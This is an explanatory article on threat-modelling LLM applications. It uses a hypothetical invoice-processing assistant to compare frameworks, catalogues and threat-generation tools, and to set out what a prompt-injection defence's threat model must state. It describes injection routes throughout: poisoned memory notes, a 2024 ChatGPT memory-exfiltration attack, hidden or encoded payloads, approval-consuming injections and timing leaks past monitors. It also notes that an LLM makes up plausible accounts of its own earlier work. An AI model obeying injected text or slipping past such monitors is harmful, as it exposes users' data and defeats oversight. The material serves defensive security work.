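The team asks each question about each LLM component in its diagram, and still applies STRIDE to the whole system. Some of the answers will affect only the choice of model. For instance, Shostack cites research showing that roughly 250 documents are enough to poison models of very different sizes, but a company that rents its model cannot change the training data.

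Anthropomorphisation is unusual because the fault lies in the team's own thinking. A developer might write "never reveal bank details" in the system prompt and expect the model to comply as a conscientious employee would. Shostack wonders whether such a prohibition might make the forbidden behaviour more likely. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a recap of Shostack's August talk on the subject, states as fact that these instructions tend to backfire, but neither Shostack nor the recap cites a test.

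Two of the prompts uncover threats to the invoice assistant that the OWASP categories did not readily suggest. The first is over-reliance. Officially, the clerk makes every payment decision, but the assistant decides which supplier record an invoice belongs to before the clerk sees anything. Suppose a criminal has registered a company whose name differs by one letter from a real supplier's and got it onto the supplier list. If the assistant matches the real supplier's invoice to the criminal's record, the proposed account number will agree with the one in that record, so ordinary code that compares the two numbers will find nothing wrong.

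To illustrate non-explainability, suppose a false payment gets through and an auditor wants to know why the assistant proposed it. Asking the assistant won't help. Shostack warns that an LLM will make up a plausible answer instead of accurately analysing its earlier work. If the company kept the proposal but not the context behind it, nobody can establish whether the cause was a PDF, a note in the assistant's memory or a misreading, and the same attack could work again.

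Shostack intends the eight entries as prompts, not categories. The confusion between two suppliers could count as over-reliance, hallucination or spoofing, and the team doesn't need to decide which. This avoids the problem of one attack falling into six OWASP categories.

PHANTOM-B includes no defences because, according to Shostack, other publications cover them amply and defences change faster than threats. The team has to work out for itself, for example, that it should store the context with each proposal. Leaving out defences keeps "what can go wrong?" separate from "what will we do about it?", but a team with little security experience may finish with a list of threats and no idea what to do next.

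Shostack's firm also argues against relying on catalogues. According to the recap, catalogues take a lot of training to use, and many of their findings are academic, impossible to act on or already covered by STRIDE. Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, describes engineers who spend an afternoon on a catalogue, keep finding things they already knew and lose interest. This is plausible, but it is the firm's impression of its own clients, given without figures, and the firm sells threat-modelling training. PHANTOM-B is also a list, but it fits on a wallet card.

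The white paper includes a table comparing PHANTOM-B with six alternatives. Shostack rates his own method, PHANTOM-B, low on effort and detail, and ATLAS high on both. He does not state a procedure for rating the rival methods. He rates the effort of learning another framework, MAESTRO, "very high" and notes that it does not use the four-question framework he introduced, but he does not evaluate its threats or detail. Shostack developed PHANTOM-B on projects with clients, including global banks, but reports no experiment on it.

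Some of the paper's remarks about models are out of date, including the claim that they are "shockingly bad at math". The hallucination prompt doesn't depend on that claim, because a model that is good at math can still misread an account number.

### Catalogues of known attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, bases ATLAS on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems to test them. ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. It groups techniques, the specific things attackers do, under tactics, the intermediate goals those actions serve. One technique can serve several tactics. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), for example, maps prompt injection to gaining initial access, persisting in a system, gaining higher privileges and evading defences.

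A team can use the tactics to lay out an attack in order. In the attack that plants a false note in the invoice assistant's memory, the supplier's email provides initial access, the note provides persistence, and the later email containing bank details is exfiltration (getting data out). The team can then see that the attack fails if the assistant cannot save an unchecked note. MITRE (2026) similarly mapped patterns of attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on.

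ATLAS grows quickly. Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted 14 tactics and 58 techniques, six of them specific to LLMs. By August 2026, Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* listed 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has added a filter to separate mature threats from emerging ones. The filter should help, but a team of three developers is unlikely to read a hundred techniques, let alone keep up with the changes.

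The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate project from OWASP's top ten lists, is even larger, with more than 300 pages by over 170 authors according to its *AI Security Overview*. It covers threats to assets specific to AI, such as training data, prompts and the model, and leaves the protection of an ordinary customer database to other sources. It divides the threats into those that arise during development, those that come through the model's input, and other threats to the running system.

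Readers don't need to read all of it, because a series of questions narrows down the threats. The invoice assistant's company does not train a model, so most development threats become requirements for its model provider. The company remains responsible for its prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring. The questions for agents largely overlap with Willison's check, but also cover whether the system keeps a memory, as the invoice assistant does. Each threat then links to controls, which PHANTOM-B leaves out.

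### Tools that generate threats from a diagram

The older tools are rule-based. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes OWASP's Threat Dragon as a representative example. The user draws a data flow diagram, and the tool suggests stock STRIDE threats based on each element's type and where data crosses a trust boundary.

For the invoice assistant, seven of the ten data flows cross a boundary. The usual chart assigns three categories to each data flow (tampering, information disclosure and denial of service), so those seven flows alone would produce 21 threats. These might not include prompt injection. The tool also could not have added the boundary around the memory if the team had forgotten to draw it.

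Newer tools use language models. ThreMoLIA, which Jedrzejewski and colleagues designed with an industrial partner, collects a system's diagrams, design documents and earlier threat models. It retrieves the relevant parts, along with material from catalogues such as ATLAS and the OWASP list, and gives them to an LLM, which describes the threats. A further step checks the output's quality. The tool is meant to reduce the time a security expert has to spend.

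*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compared ThreMoLIA with the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, a rule-based tool built on STRIDE. The comparison used two deliberately vulnerable applications built for training and testing. AzureGoat is a cloud application with 7 known flaws, and VulnBank is a banking application with 63, including 10 in an AI customer support feature.

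Both tools received an architecture diagram and a data flow diagram but not the list of flaws. An expert then marked a flaw as covered if at least one generated threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable. The score was

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{V_{\text{covered}}}{V_{\text{known}}},$$

where $V_{\text{known}}$ is the number of known flaws and $V_{\text{covered}}$ is the number that the threats covered.

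| Application | Known flaws | Microsoft tool | ThreMoLIA, diagrams only | ThreMoLIA, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| VulnBank | 63 | 35 | 46 | 58 |

The Microsoft tool found all of VulnBank's session management and client-side flaws but missed all ten AI flaws. ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all ten.

The total of 58 favors ThreMoLIA in the comparison, because it combines the results of two configurations that also used extra project documentation. On the diagrams alone, ThreMoLIA found 11 more flaws than the Microsoft tool, but up to ten of those could be the AI flaws, so it may have been barely better at finding conventional ones. With the documentation, it found 48 of the 53 conventional flaws, compared with the Microsoft tool's 35, so much of its advantage there may come from being able to read more material.

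Adamov and colleagues both built ThreMoLIA and ran the test. Their measure ignores false alarms, so a tool that listed every threat in every catalogue would score close to 100%. They reply that an automatic check removes hallucinated threats, and that a threat without a matching flaw can still be valid, since there is no upper limit on valid threats. That is true, but somebody has to read them all, and the paper does not say how many there were. The training data for GPT-5, the underlying model, may also have included the two public applications used in the test. The researchers renamed both applications, but that would not disguise a familiar design.

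The rule-based tool's failure on AI flaws is the most useful result, because none of these objections accounts for it. Such a tool can suggest only the threats in its library, and this tool's library apparently had none that covered a chatbot's weaknesses.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well general models and models adapted to the field sort threats to 5G networks into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable use. These results may not apply to ThreMoLIA, because sorting threats is a different task from finding them and ThreMoLIA's model had catalogues and design documents to draw on.

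### A trial at a small German firm

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three threat-modeling methods made for AI on a real system that resembles the invoice assistant. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports for them. It has 10 processes (3 of them assisted by LLMs), 7 data stores and 27 data flows.

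The researchers found the methods through a search that returned 337 papers, of which eight described suitable techniques. They chose these three:

- AIaaS groups a system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats and possible remedies for each group.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that adds AI assets such as prompts to the diagram and draws on ATLAS and the AI Exchange.

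The researchers themselves applied each method to the parts of the system that involved AI and compared the resulting threats with OWASP's 2025 list.

| OWASP category (2025) | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
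| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the nine categories that applied, AIaaS covered three and the other two methods covered four each. All three methods were better at finding attacks on the model than weaknesses in the system around it. This would be a serious gap for the invoice assistant, because a team would be most likely to think of requiring the clerk's approval for certain emails when considering excessive agency.

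The table may understate what the methods found, because the researchers left a category empty when it was unclear whether a threat matched it. AIaaS does include evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates an input to change the model's behaviour, and a more generous reader might have counted those as prompt injection. The test also assumes the OWASP list is the right standard, so a method would get no credit for finding a threat outside it.

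Seven of the firm's developers then rated the methods on a six-point scale across seven dimensions. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven, and did especially well on finding AI threats and on the effort that regular use would take. AIaaS scored higher than ADMIn on finding relevant threats, revealing ones the developers would have missed, suggesting clear remedies and fitting into existing work. One likely reason is that much of ADMIn covers attacks on models, and the firm rents its models. All three methods scored lowest on threats involving how people use the system, which matches their failure to cover excessive agency.

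However, the developers had only read a report on the methods and their results and had not used any of the methods, so their ratings of effort are guesses. The report also included how each method had performed against the OWASP list, which probably influenced the scores. The developers' comments may be more informative than their ratings. They considered prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure the most valuable findings, and one developer admitted that the team would not have noticed the risk of leaking data through cloud APIs. To adopt any of the methods, they wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to their existing ticket system.

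### Which aid suits which team

A small team that rents its model, like the invoice assistant's, should probably start with its most valuable assets, using STRIDE for the whole system and PHANTOM-B for the parts that call the model. The evidence for this order is weak, since it rests on one comparison between two automotive teams and on Shostack's experience with clients, but both aids are free and quick to try. The team can then check for omissions by answering the AI Exchange's questions, and look up the controls for the threats that apply. Companies that must meet the EU's AI Act have another reason to use the Exchange, because the project has contributed 70 pages to a European standard for the Act.

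ATLAS is better suited to organisations with people who test or monitor systems full time. These people can turn its techniques into trial attacks and alerts. Cunningham and Dotter describe work on ready-made playbooks for this, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. ATLAS is probably more than developers need if they only want to know what could go wrong with one application.

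Generating threats automatically makes most sense for an organisation with many systems, or with diagrams too large to go through by hand, and it requires somebody with the time and knowledge to discard the threats that don't apply. A rule-based STRIDE tool is not enough for an LLM application. Even with a tool made for AI, a person should consider what each of the model's permissions would let an attacker do, since none of the three methods used at the German firm identified excessive agency as a threat.

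## What a threat model for a prompt-injection defence must state

Once a team knows how injected text could harm its system, it usually adds a defence and then has to tell people what the defence achieves. "Protected against prompt injection" is too vague to test. A monitor that stops the invoice assistant from emailing bank details to strangers does nothing about a false payment proposal, yet a vendor could use that phrase to sell it. A precise claim needs nine items:

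- the assets the defence protects
- the trust label of every source of text
- the channels the attacker controls
- what the attacker knows
- what the attacker can observe
- what an obeyed instruction can do
- which components must work correctly
- what counts as a breach
- what the defence leaves out

### Assets

Narisetty and colleagues name two kinds of asset for an agent: the integrity of its consequential actions, such as emails and payments, and the confidentiality of the data it can reach. Protecting one does not protect the other. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence, FIDES, with a separate policy for each.

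The confidentiality policy lets a tool call send information only to people entitled to read it. This policy alone would stop the invoice assistant from sending one supplier's bank details to another, but an injected email could still make the assistant tell a supplier that the company had cancelled an order, because that message contains no secret. The integrity policy allows a consequential call only if nothing untrusted influenced it. It would prevent the false cancellation, but if it were the only policy, the assistant could still misunderstand the clerk and email the bank details to the wrong supplier. If a threat model names no assets, readers will probably assume that the defence protects both confidentiality and integrity.

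### Trust labels

A trust label is the status a system gives to a source of text, and it determines what that text may influence. Narisetty and colleagues say the standard practice is to label the system prompt and the user's own input as trusted and everything else as untrusted, including emails, files, tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents.

In systems that use information-flow control, the labels travel with the data. FIDES can label each item with the people who may read it, $R$, and the people who may have written it, $W$. Anything derived from two items $x$ and $y$ then gets the labels

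$$R_{xy} = R_x \cap R_y, \qquad W_{xy} = W_x \cup W_y.$$

For example, the invoice assistant might draft a reply using both a supplier's record, which the accounts staff and that supplier may read, and an internal note about a price dispute, which only the accounts staff may read. Only the accounts staff may then read the draft, so the monitor would block any attempt to email it to the supplier. These rules are simple to enforce, but they work only if somebody has labelled the original sources correctly. Narisetty and colleagues consider this labelling step under-specified in every system they surveyed. They also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if somebody forgot to label it.

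The assumption that the user's input is trusted fails most easily when the user pastes something. If the clerk pastes text from a supplier's website, the application labels all of it as the clerk's. The vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise give authority to a user's message but not to text quoted inside it. But the application receives the message as one string and cannot detect where the quotation starts. A separate box for pasted text would help, but only if the clerk remembered to use it.

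An injection pasted into the user's request can do particular damage when the defence derives its rules from that request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system in which an LLM reads the request and writes a policy listing the tool calls the agent may make. They assume the request is benign. If the user has pasted an attacker's text into it, the attacker can influence the policy.

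Internal senders are another weak point. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trusts emails from internal senders, so its restrictions on untrusted text do not apply to instructions from an attacker inside the organisation. Nor do they apply to an outsider who has stolen an employee's password. A request for confidential details of a share offering may be routine from one sender and an attack from another, but the trust label records only what the system's policy says about the source. The paper therefore argues that even a trusted source should not authorise every instruction it contains. The user's task and the organisation's policy should still limit what those instructions can make the system do.

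Labels can also fail in memory, where an agent may save a note from a supplier's email and later treat it as trusted guidance. Chang and colleagues point out that a defence can correctly limit what an email may do today and still miss this if it doesn't control what the agent writes to memory and how the agent reuses it. The note should keep the label of the email it came from. This is inconvenient, because the clerk must then confirm the address before an untrusted note about where to send receipts can redirect an email.

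Labelling channels is also too coarse when people differ in which instructions they are allowed to give. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models that screened job applications. One request told the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. This was an attack if it came from an ordinary evaluator, but an HR administrator was entitled to make such an exception.

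When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied with unauthorised requests about 65% of the time. A blanket ban on overrides reduced this to 6%, as did a rule that permitted them only for authorised roles. Marking the user's text with a special character between words reduced it further, to about 1%. If Roy and colleagues had measured only resistance to attacks, the ban would have looked as good as the rule based on roles, even though it also forbids legitimate exceptions. With roles and marking together, three of the four models carried out every authorised request.

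These controls were still instructions to a model, and Roy and colleagues conclude that the application itself must establish who the user is and enforce permissions for consequential actions. For the invoice assistant, a request to change a supplier's bank details might be valid if it comes from the finance manager, unauthorised if it comes from the clerk, and an attack if it comes from an email. The threat model should record who may request which actions, and the application should check each request against the signed-in account.

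### The attacker's channels and knowledge

A channel is any route by which the attacker's text can reach the model. The invoice assistant's attacker controls emails and attachments and, through them, some of the notes in memory. If suppliers could edit their own records through a web portal, those records would be a channel too, and a defence that trusted them would protect less than its developers thought. The threat model must also state how many attempts the attacker can make, because anyone can send the assistant a hundred emails.

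Researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Damianakis and Psounis assume an attacker who knows what kind of system prompt an application uses but not its exact text, while Narisetty and colleagues assume one who knows the whole design, including the defence, and adapts to it. A defence that relies on a secret marker around untrusted text might work against the less informed attacker but fail as soon as the marker leaks. Unless a team says which attacker it assumes, a deployer learns very little from its reported success, even if the report is true.

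### What counts as a breach

The simplest definition of a breach, that the model obeys an instruction in untrusted text, can be too strict. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which Alice has authorised her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails an instruction to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys, but the attacker learns only what a genuine request would have revealed. Noninterference, a classical standard in computer security, is also too strict here. It requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on private data, which would rule out answering genuine requests as well.

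Dongol's formal account compares the deployed agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same runtime monitor (the ordinary code that allows or blocks each tool call), but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The deployed agent is relatively secure if an injection lets the attacker learn nothing that the reference agent would not already reveal.

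To make this exact, let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be two possible values of the private data. An agent leaks the difference between them if the attacker can send the same text in both cases and observe different results. Writing $O$ for the deployed agent and $V$ for the reference agent, relative security requires that for every such pair

$$\text{leak}_O(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{leak}_V(\sigma_1, \sigma_2),$$

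where both agents start with the same memory and the same trusted inputs. The attacker's text may differ between the two agents. A genuine meeting request makes the reference agent reveal the calendar, so Alice's assistant is secure against the injection. Now suppose the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send that too. No email could make the reference agent send the code, so the assistant is insecure.

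This definition permits some injections that reveal more than the assistant normally would. For example, the invoice assistant might tell suppliers whether an account number they quote matches the one on file. A supplier could then tell any two possible account numbers apart by quoting one of them, so an injection that made the assistant send the entire number would not count as a new leak. Dongol therefore gives a stricter version, which counts sending the whole number as a leak because the text sent to the reference agent may depend on the attacker's text but not on the secret.

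Both versions concern only what the attacker learns, so an injection that made the assistant propose a false payment would not count as a breach if it revealed nothing. The company would also need a definition that covers this case, perhaps that a breach occurs when a supplier's text changes the account on a payment proposal without the finance manager's approval.

### What the attacker sees and what an obeyed instruction can do

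Dongol's threat model has three axes: observation, control of the model, and injection. A defence can be secure at one point on an axis and leak at another.

A threat model must state what the attacker can observe of the agent. An event-level attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that reach them. A step-level attacker also sees when each step happens, and an attacker "with views" may see which requests the monitor refuses. These differences matter even if no message contains private data. Suppose the monitor lets an agent fetch a single harmless web page. An injection could make the agent fetch that page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. An attacker who sees whether the fetch went out learns whether the secret is 0. The event-level analysis misses this leak because it compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between consecutive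 reads.

In Dongol's account, the attacker controls which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them. A proof that covers every such choice holds for any model that fits this description, however readily it follows injected instructions. But the timing must be fixed in advance, so the account does not cover a model whose obedience depends on a secret it has read or on the monitor's response.

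The injection axis describes what an obeyed instruction can do. It might make a single tool call or run a whole program. If a separate model reads untrusted text and answers questions about it, the injection might only corrupt an answer. In Dongol's example, the monitor has revoked the web tool, but the plan still needs to send an email. An injected program makes no tool calls but copies a secret into the variable that holds the email's text, and the plan then sends it. Anyone who assumed that injections could only make tool calls would have judged this agent safe.

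### Revoking tools and approving calls

Dongol uses small example agents to show which controls prevent leaks. In one, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her the summary. It also has a tool that fetches web pages, which this task doesn't need. An injection in the email makes the agent fetch a page on the attacker's server with the account number in the address. This agent is insecure compared with the reference agent, which never fetches anything. If the monitor revokes the web tool when the agent reads the email, the model can still request the fetch, but the monitor refuses it and the attacker sees nothing, so the agent is relatively secure.

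The timing of the revocation matters. In another set of examples, the agent can send messages, and the plan specifies when the monitor should revoke that ability.

| Order of steps | What an injection can leak |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, revoke sending | The secret |
| Read the email, revoke sending, read a secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Revoke sending, then read the email | Nothing, if each injection is a single call |

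Approval lets an agent keep using a tool after it has read untrusted text, but the protection this gives depends on what the person approves. Suppose Alice approves a reply and the monitor then allows the next message, whatever its content. An injected message containing private data can go out first and use up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply Alice wanted.

If Alice instead approves the exact arguments of the call, an injected message gets through only when it is identical to the approved reply. Dongol proves this secure at the event level against injections that try to send messages, provided the model eventually stops obeying them. A step-level attacker can still tell from the timing when the private data equals the approved reply, because the injected copy then leaves one step early. Few suppliers could exploit that against the invoice assistant, and a button marked "approve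 next email" would be a much bigger weakness.

### The fence theorem

Dongol calls a monitor that revokes tools at the first untrusted read a fence. The fence theorem states that an agent with a fence is relatively secure at the event level, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

- The fence revokes every tool that an injection can call, at or before the first untrusted read.
- Nothing grants those tools back.
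- Each injection is a single tool call.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance.
- The run is finite.

Before the first untrusted read, the context contains no untrusted text for the model to follow. After that read, the monitor silently refuses every injected call. The reference agent can wait during these refusals and then take the same next step, so an event-level attacker sees the same messages from both agents. The match also satisfies the stricter version of relative security. Dongol produced the proofs with Claude's help. Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified them.

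An assistant that works through a mailbox needs its tools back for the next email. Returning them in the same session causes a leak, because the previous email is still in the context and the model may yet obey an injection in it. The theorem extends to endless loops if the monitor returns the tools only at the start of a fresh session, which clears the context, and if the model cannot keep obeying injections forever.

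The fence can make an agent much less useful. The invoice assistant has to read a supplier's email before it can answer, so a fence on its email tool would stop it from replying. Relative security does not measure this loss of usefulness, since the reference agent runs under the same fence and cannot reply either. A monitor that refuses everything is perfectly secure by this definition, so the team must check separately that the assistant can still do its job.

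Revoking fewer tools than the theorem requires can make matters worse. If the plan emails a secret to someone by design, an injection that sends that person the same secret through the web tool reveals nothing new. But revoking only the email tool stops the reference agent from disclosing the secret, so the injected disclosure becomes a leak.

The account also omits several things that matter to real agents: injections that make an agent act without leaking anything, multi-agent systems, mistakes in the plan, and tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine the attacker runs. It also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. The invoice assistant is currently such an agent. To use the theorem, the team would have to rebuild it so that the clerk's request determines the steps before the assistant opens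 any email.

### Components assumed to be sound

Every guarantee relies on some components working correctly. Dongol lists seven assumptions about the deployment. The right-hand column shows how the invoice assistant might violate each.

| Assumption | What it requires | A possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Trusted code runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change steps | The model chooses the next step itself |
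| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | The assistant opens links in a browser the monitor doesn't control |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read | The application loads the whole mailbox at the start |
| Silent denials | The attacker cannot see the effect of a refused request | The supplier receives a notice that a reply was blocked |
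| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | The clerk's review screen loads an image from the supplier's server |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted text | A note from Monday's email returns on Thursday |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to a source that counts as trusted | Suppliers can edit the records that the assistant trusts |

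The memory problem occurred in a 2024 attack on ChatGPT. A page or document that the user asked about made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose address contained the user's messages, and displaying the image sent those messages to the attacker. Dongol models this as a fence that revokes the image tool when the agent reads a web page but not when it loads its memory, so the tool is still available when the stored instruction enters the context. The leak disappears from the model if the monitor also treats loading the memory as an untrusted read.

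### Defences inside and outside the model

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in data, or use a filter, often another model, to detect injected text. These methods are easy to add because they need no plan and no labels on sources. They can also help where labels fail, and Chang and colleagues say that insider attacks and mislabelled sources still require a detector's judgment. But their success depends on the model or filter reacting correctly to text nobody has seen before.

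Dongol shows that marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it guarantees nothing if the attacker can choose the model's behaviour. For any reversible marking, there is a possible model that reacts to the marked text exactly as another would react to the original. The agent is secure if the model never obeys marked text, so the team would have to state that assumption in the threat model. Testing can only estimate how often the assumption holds.

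CaMeL, FIDES and Progent enforce their rules in ordinary code outside the model. CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), in which one model plans the task and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and answers questions about it but has no tools. An injection can therefore corrupt an answer but cannot add a tool call. CaMeL runs the plan in a custom interpreter that tags each value with its origin and permitted readers and checks these tags before every tool call.

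Dongol models a version of this design in which the quarantined model drafts a reply from private notes and an attacker's email. The draft counts as private because the notes are private. The monitor therefore blocks it, which prevents the leak but also stops an honest reply. In a variant, the plan sends either 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so the monitor allows them, but the choice between them can reveal something about the notes. Dongol did not model CaMeL's stricter mode, which is meant to prevent this.

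FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, but only when the text would change the label of the context. It stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The invoice assistant could then attach a supplier's PDF to an email for the clerk without the planner reading it.

If the planner needs information about the contents, it can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. For example, if the answer to "Is this email an invoice?" must be yes or no, the untrusted email can influence the next step by at most one bit. A policy can allow such answers and still block free text. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES's release in the company's Agent Framework, which makes it the easiest of these information-flow designs for an ordinary team to try.

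Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. An LLM writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since an injection could influence those proposals, a separate solver, which settles questions of logic, compares the old policy $P$ with the new policy $P'$. With $A(P)$ for the set of calls that $P$ allows, Progent applies the change automatically only if

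$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

The agent's permissions can shrink automatically, but any change that would allow something new needs approval. The operator can, however, configure Progent to approve every expansion, which removes this guarantee. Shi and colleagues used that setting in their main tests to represent a careless user.

Progent is the easiest of the three to add to an existing agent, because it sits between the agent and its tools. But Narisetty and colleagues note that it does not track where an argument came from. If the rules allow the invoice assistant to email a supplier with any text, an attacker can use an injection to choose that text.

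| Defence | What must hold | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model ignores injected instructions, including unfamiliar ones | Any injection the model obeys anyway |
| Filters | The filter recognises every injection that the model would obey | Any injection the filter misses |
| CaMeL | The user's request contains no attacker's text, and the interpreter, tags and policies are correct | Misleading text, and some leaks through timing or the choice of steps |
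| FIDES | The user's messages, system prompt and tool descriptions contain no attacker's text, and the labels and policies are correct | Leaks through timing or the sequence of tool calls |
| Progent | The user's request contains no attacker's text, the rules are correct, and the approver judges well | Harm through permitted calls, and misleading text |

The entry on tool descriptions is easy to overlook. Costa and colleagues trust these descriptions in FIDES, but the vendor documents summarised by Damianakis and Psounis give no authority to descriptions that arrive through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. FIDES's guarantee may therefore not apply unchanged when a team installs a stranger's tool.

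The outside defences also depend on people writing good policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees rely heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them. But a team can read a policy and inspect the code that enforces it, whereas inspecting a model won't show whether it will ignore an injection in the next email. For the invoice assistant, an outside defence should therefore protect the most serious actions, while training and filters reduce the number of injections that reach it.

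### The items filled in for one defence

The invoice assistant must reply to emails it has read, so its team might choose approval of exact calls over a fence. The team would then claim: "No email leaves the assistant unless the clerk has approved its exact recipient, text and attachments." The team makes this claim under the conditions listed below.

The exclusions need as much care as the rest, because without them a deployer could reasonably think that the defence also protects payments. The assumption about the clerk is probably the weakest entry, because people who approve many messages stop reading them closely, and an attacker can write an email to win approval.

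| Item | Entry for the approval of outgoing email |
|---|---|
| Assets | The confidentiality of bank details and other private data in outgoing email, and the integrity of the emails the company sends |
| Trust labels | Trusted: the system prompt, requests the clerk types, the clerk's approvals, and supplier records that only staff can edit. Untrusted: all emails, including internal ones, attachments, pasted text, notes in memory, and anything the model writes after reading these |
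| Attacker's channels | Any number of emails and attachments, possibly from a real supplier's or colleague's account, and notes in memory that derive from them |
| Attacker's knowledge | The full design, including the system prompt and the approval rule, but not the clerk's password |
| Attacker's observations | The contents, order and arrival times of emails sent to them, but not refused requests |
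| Effect of an obeyed instruction | The model may request any tool call, using anything in its context. It may also alter drafts, payment proposals and notes |
| Components assumed sound | The monitor checks every outgoing email and uses each approval once. The mail system sends exactly what the monitor passes. The sign-in system identifies the clerk. The review screen shows the full email and loads nothing from outside. The clerk reads it before approving |
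| Breach | An email leaves without approval, differs from the approved version, or leaves twice on one approval |
| Exclusions | False payment proposals, misleading summaries, false notes in memory, harmful emails that the clerk approves, data exposed at the model provider, and anything a supplier could infer from the timing of replies |

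## Which attacks a defence covers, and how to test the claim

A reviewer can check the claim about approved emails by reading the monitor's code, because the code either enforces the rule or doesn't. Many other claims need trials, such as claims about how often the model obeys a supplier's text or how often a filter misses that text. The results depend heavily on which attacks the testers try.

The claim that a defence "resists prompt injection" doesn't specify the attacks, the number of attempts or the outcome that would prove it wrong. A team that tries forty crude attacks and a team that spends a week refining a single one could reach opposite conclusions about the same defence.

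Whether a piece of text is an attack depends on the user's task as well as the wording. Chang and colleagues describe a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent that sends the report has obeyed an injection if the user asked for a summary, but has acted correctly if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. A test case must therefore include the user's task and the system as well as the injected text.

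Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker reaches their goal. These two units can give very different results. If a criminal sends the invoice assistant fifty emails and one works, the rate is 2% per attempt, even though the criminal has succeeded against the company.

### Nine properties of an attack

In November 2026 Chang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, published a taxonomy of indirect prompt injection that has nine dimensions, each with two values. They included a dimension only if no other dimension could express it and it changed what a defence must observe, where the defence must act or what the defence must assume. In the table, a payload is a piece of text that carries all or part of an attack.

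| Dimension | Values | What it changes for a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | Restrictions on untrusted text do not apply to an attack from a trusted source |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | A filter that inspects each input separately may see only harmless pieces |
| Presentation visibility | Visible or hidden | A person can review only what the screen shows |
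| Instruction interpretability | Directly interpretable, or needs translation or decoding | A reviewer or a small filter may not understand text that the model understands |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | A trial run that does not meet the condition will find nothing |
| Agent state modification | Leaves the agent's stored state alone or changes it | Deleting the original text does not delete a rule the agent has stored |
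| Topic relation | Off-topic or on-topic | Limiting the agent to a plan blocks unrelated actions, but not a false answer to the user's own question |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions run, or only their content | Checking the names and order of tool calls does not show that the amounts and recipients are right |
| Original-task completion | Disrupts or preserves the user's task | A correct result does not rule out an extra, harmful action |

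Visibility and interpretability are easy to confuse. The clerk can't see white text on a white page but could read it after selecting it, so a review screen that displays everything the model receives would help. The screen would do little about an encoded string in the body of an email, which the clerk can already see but can't understand.

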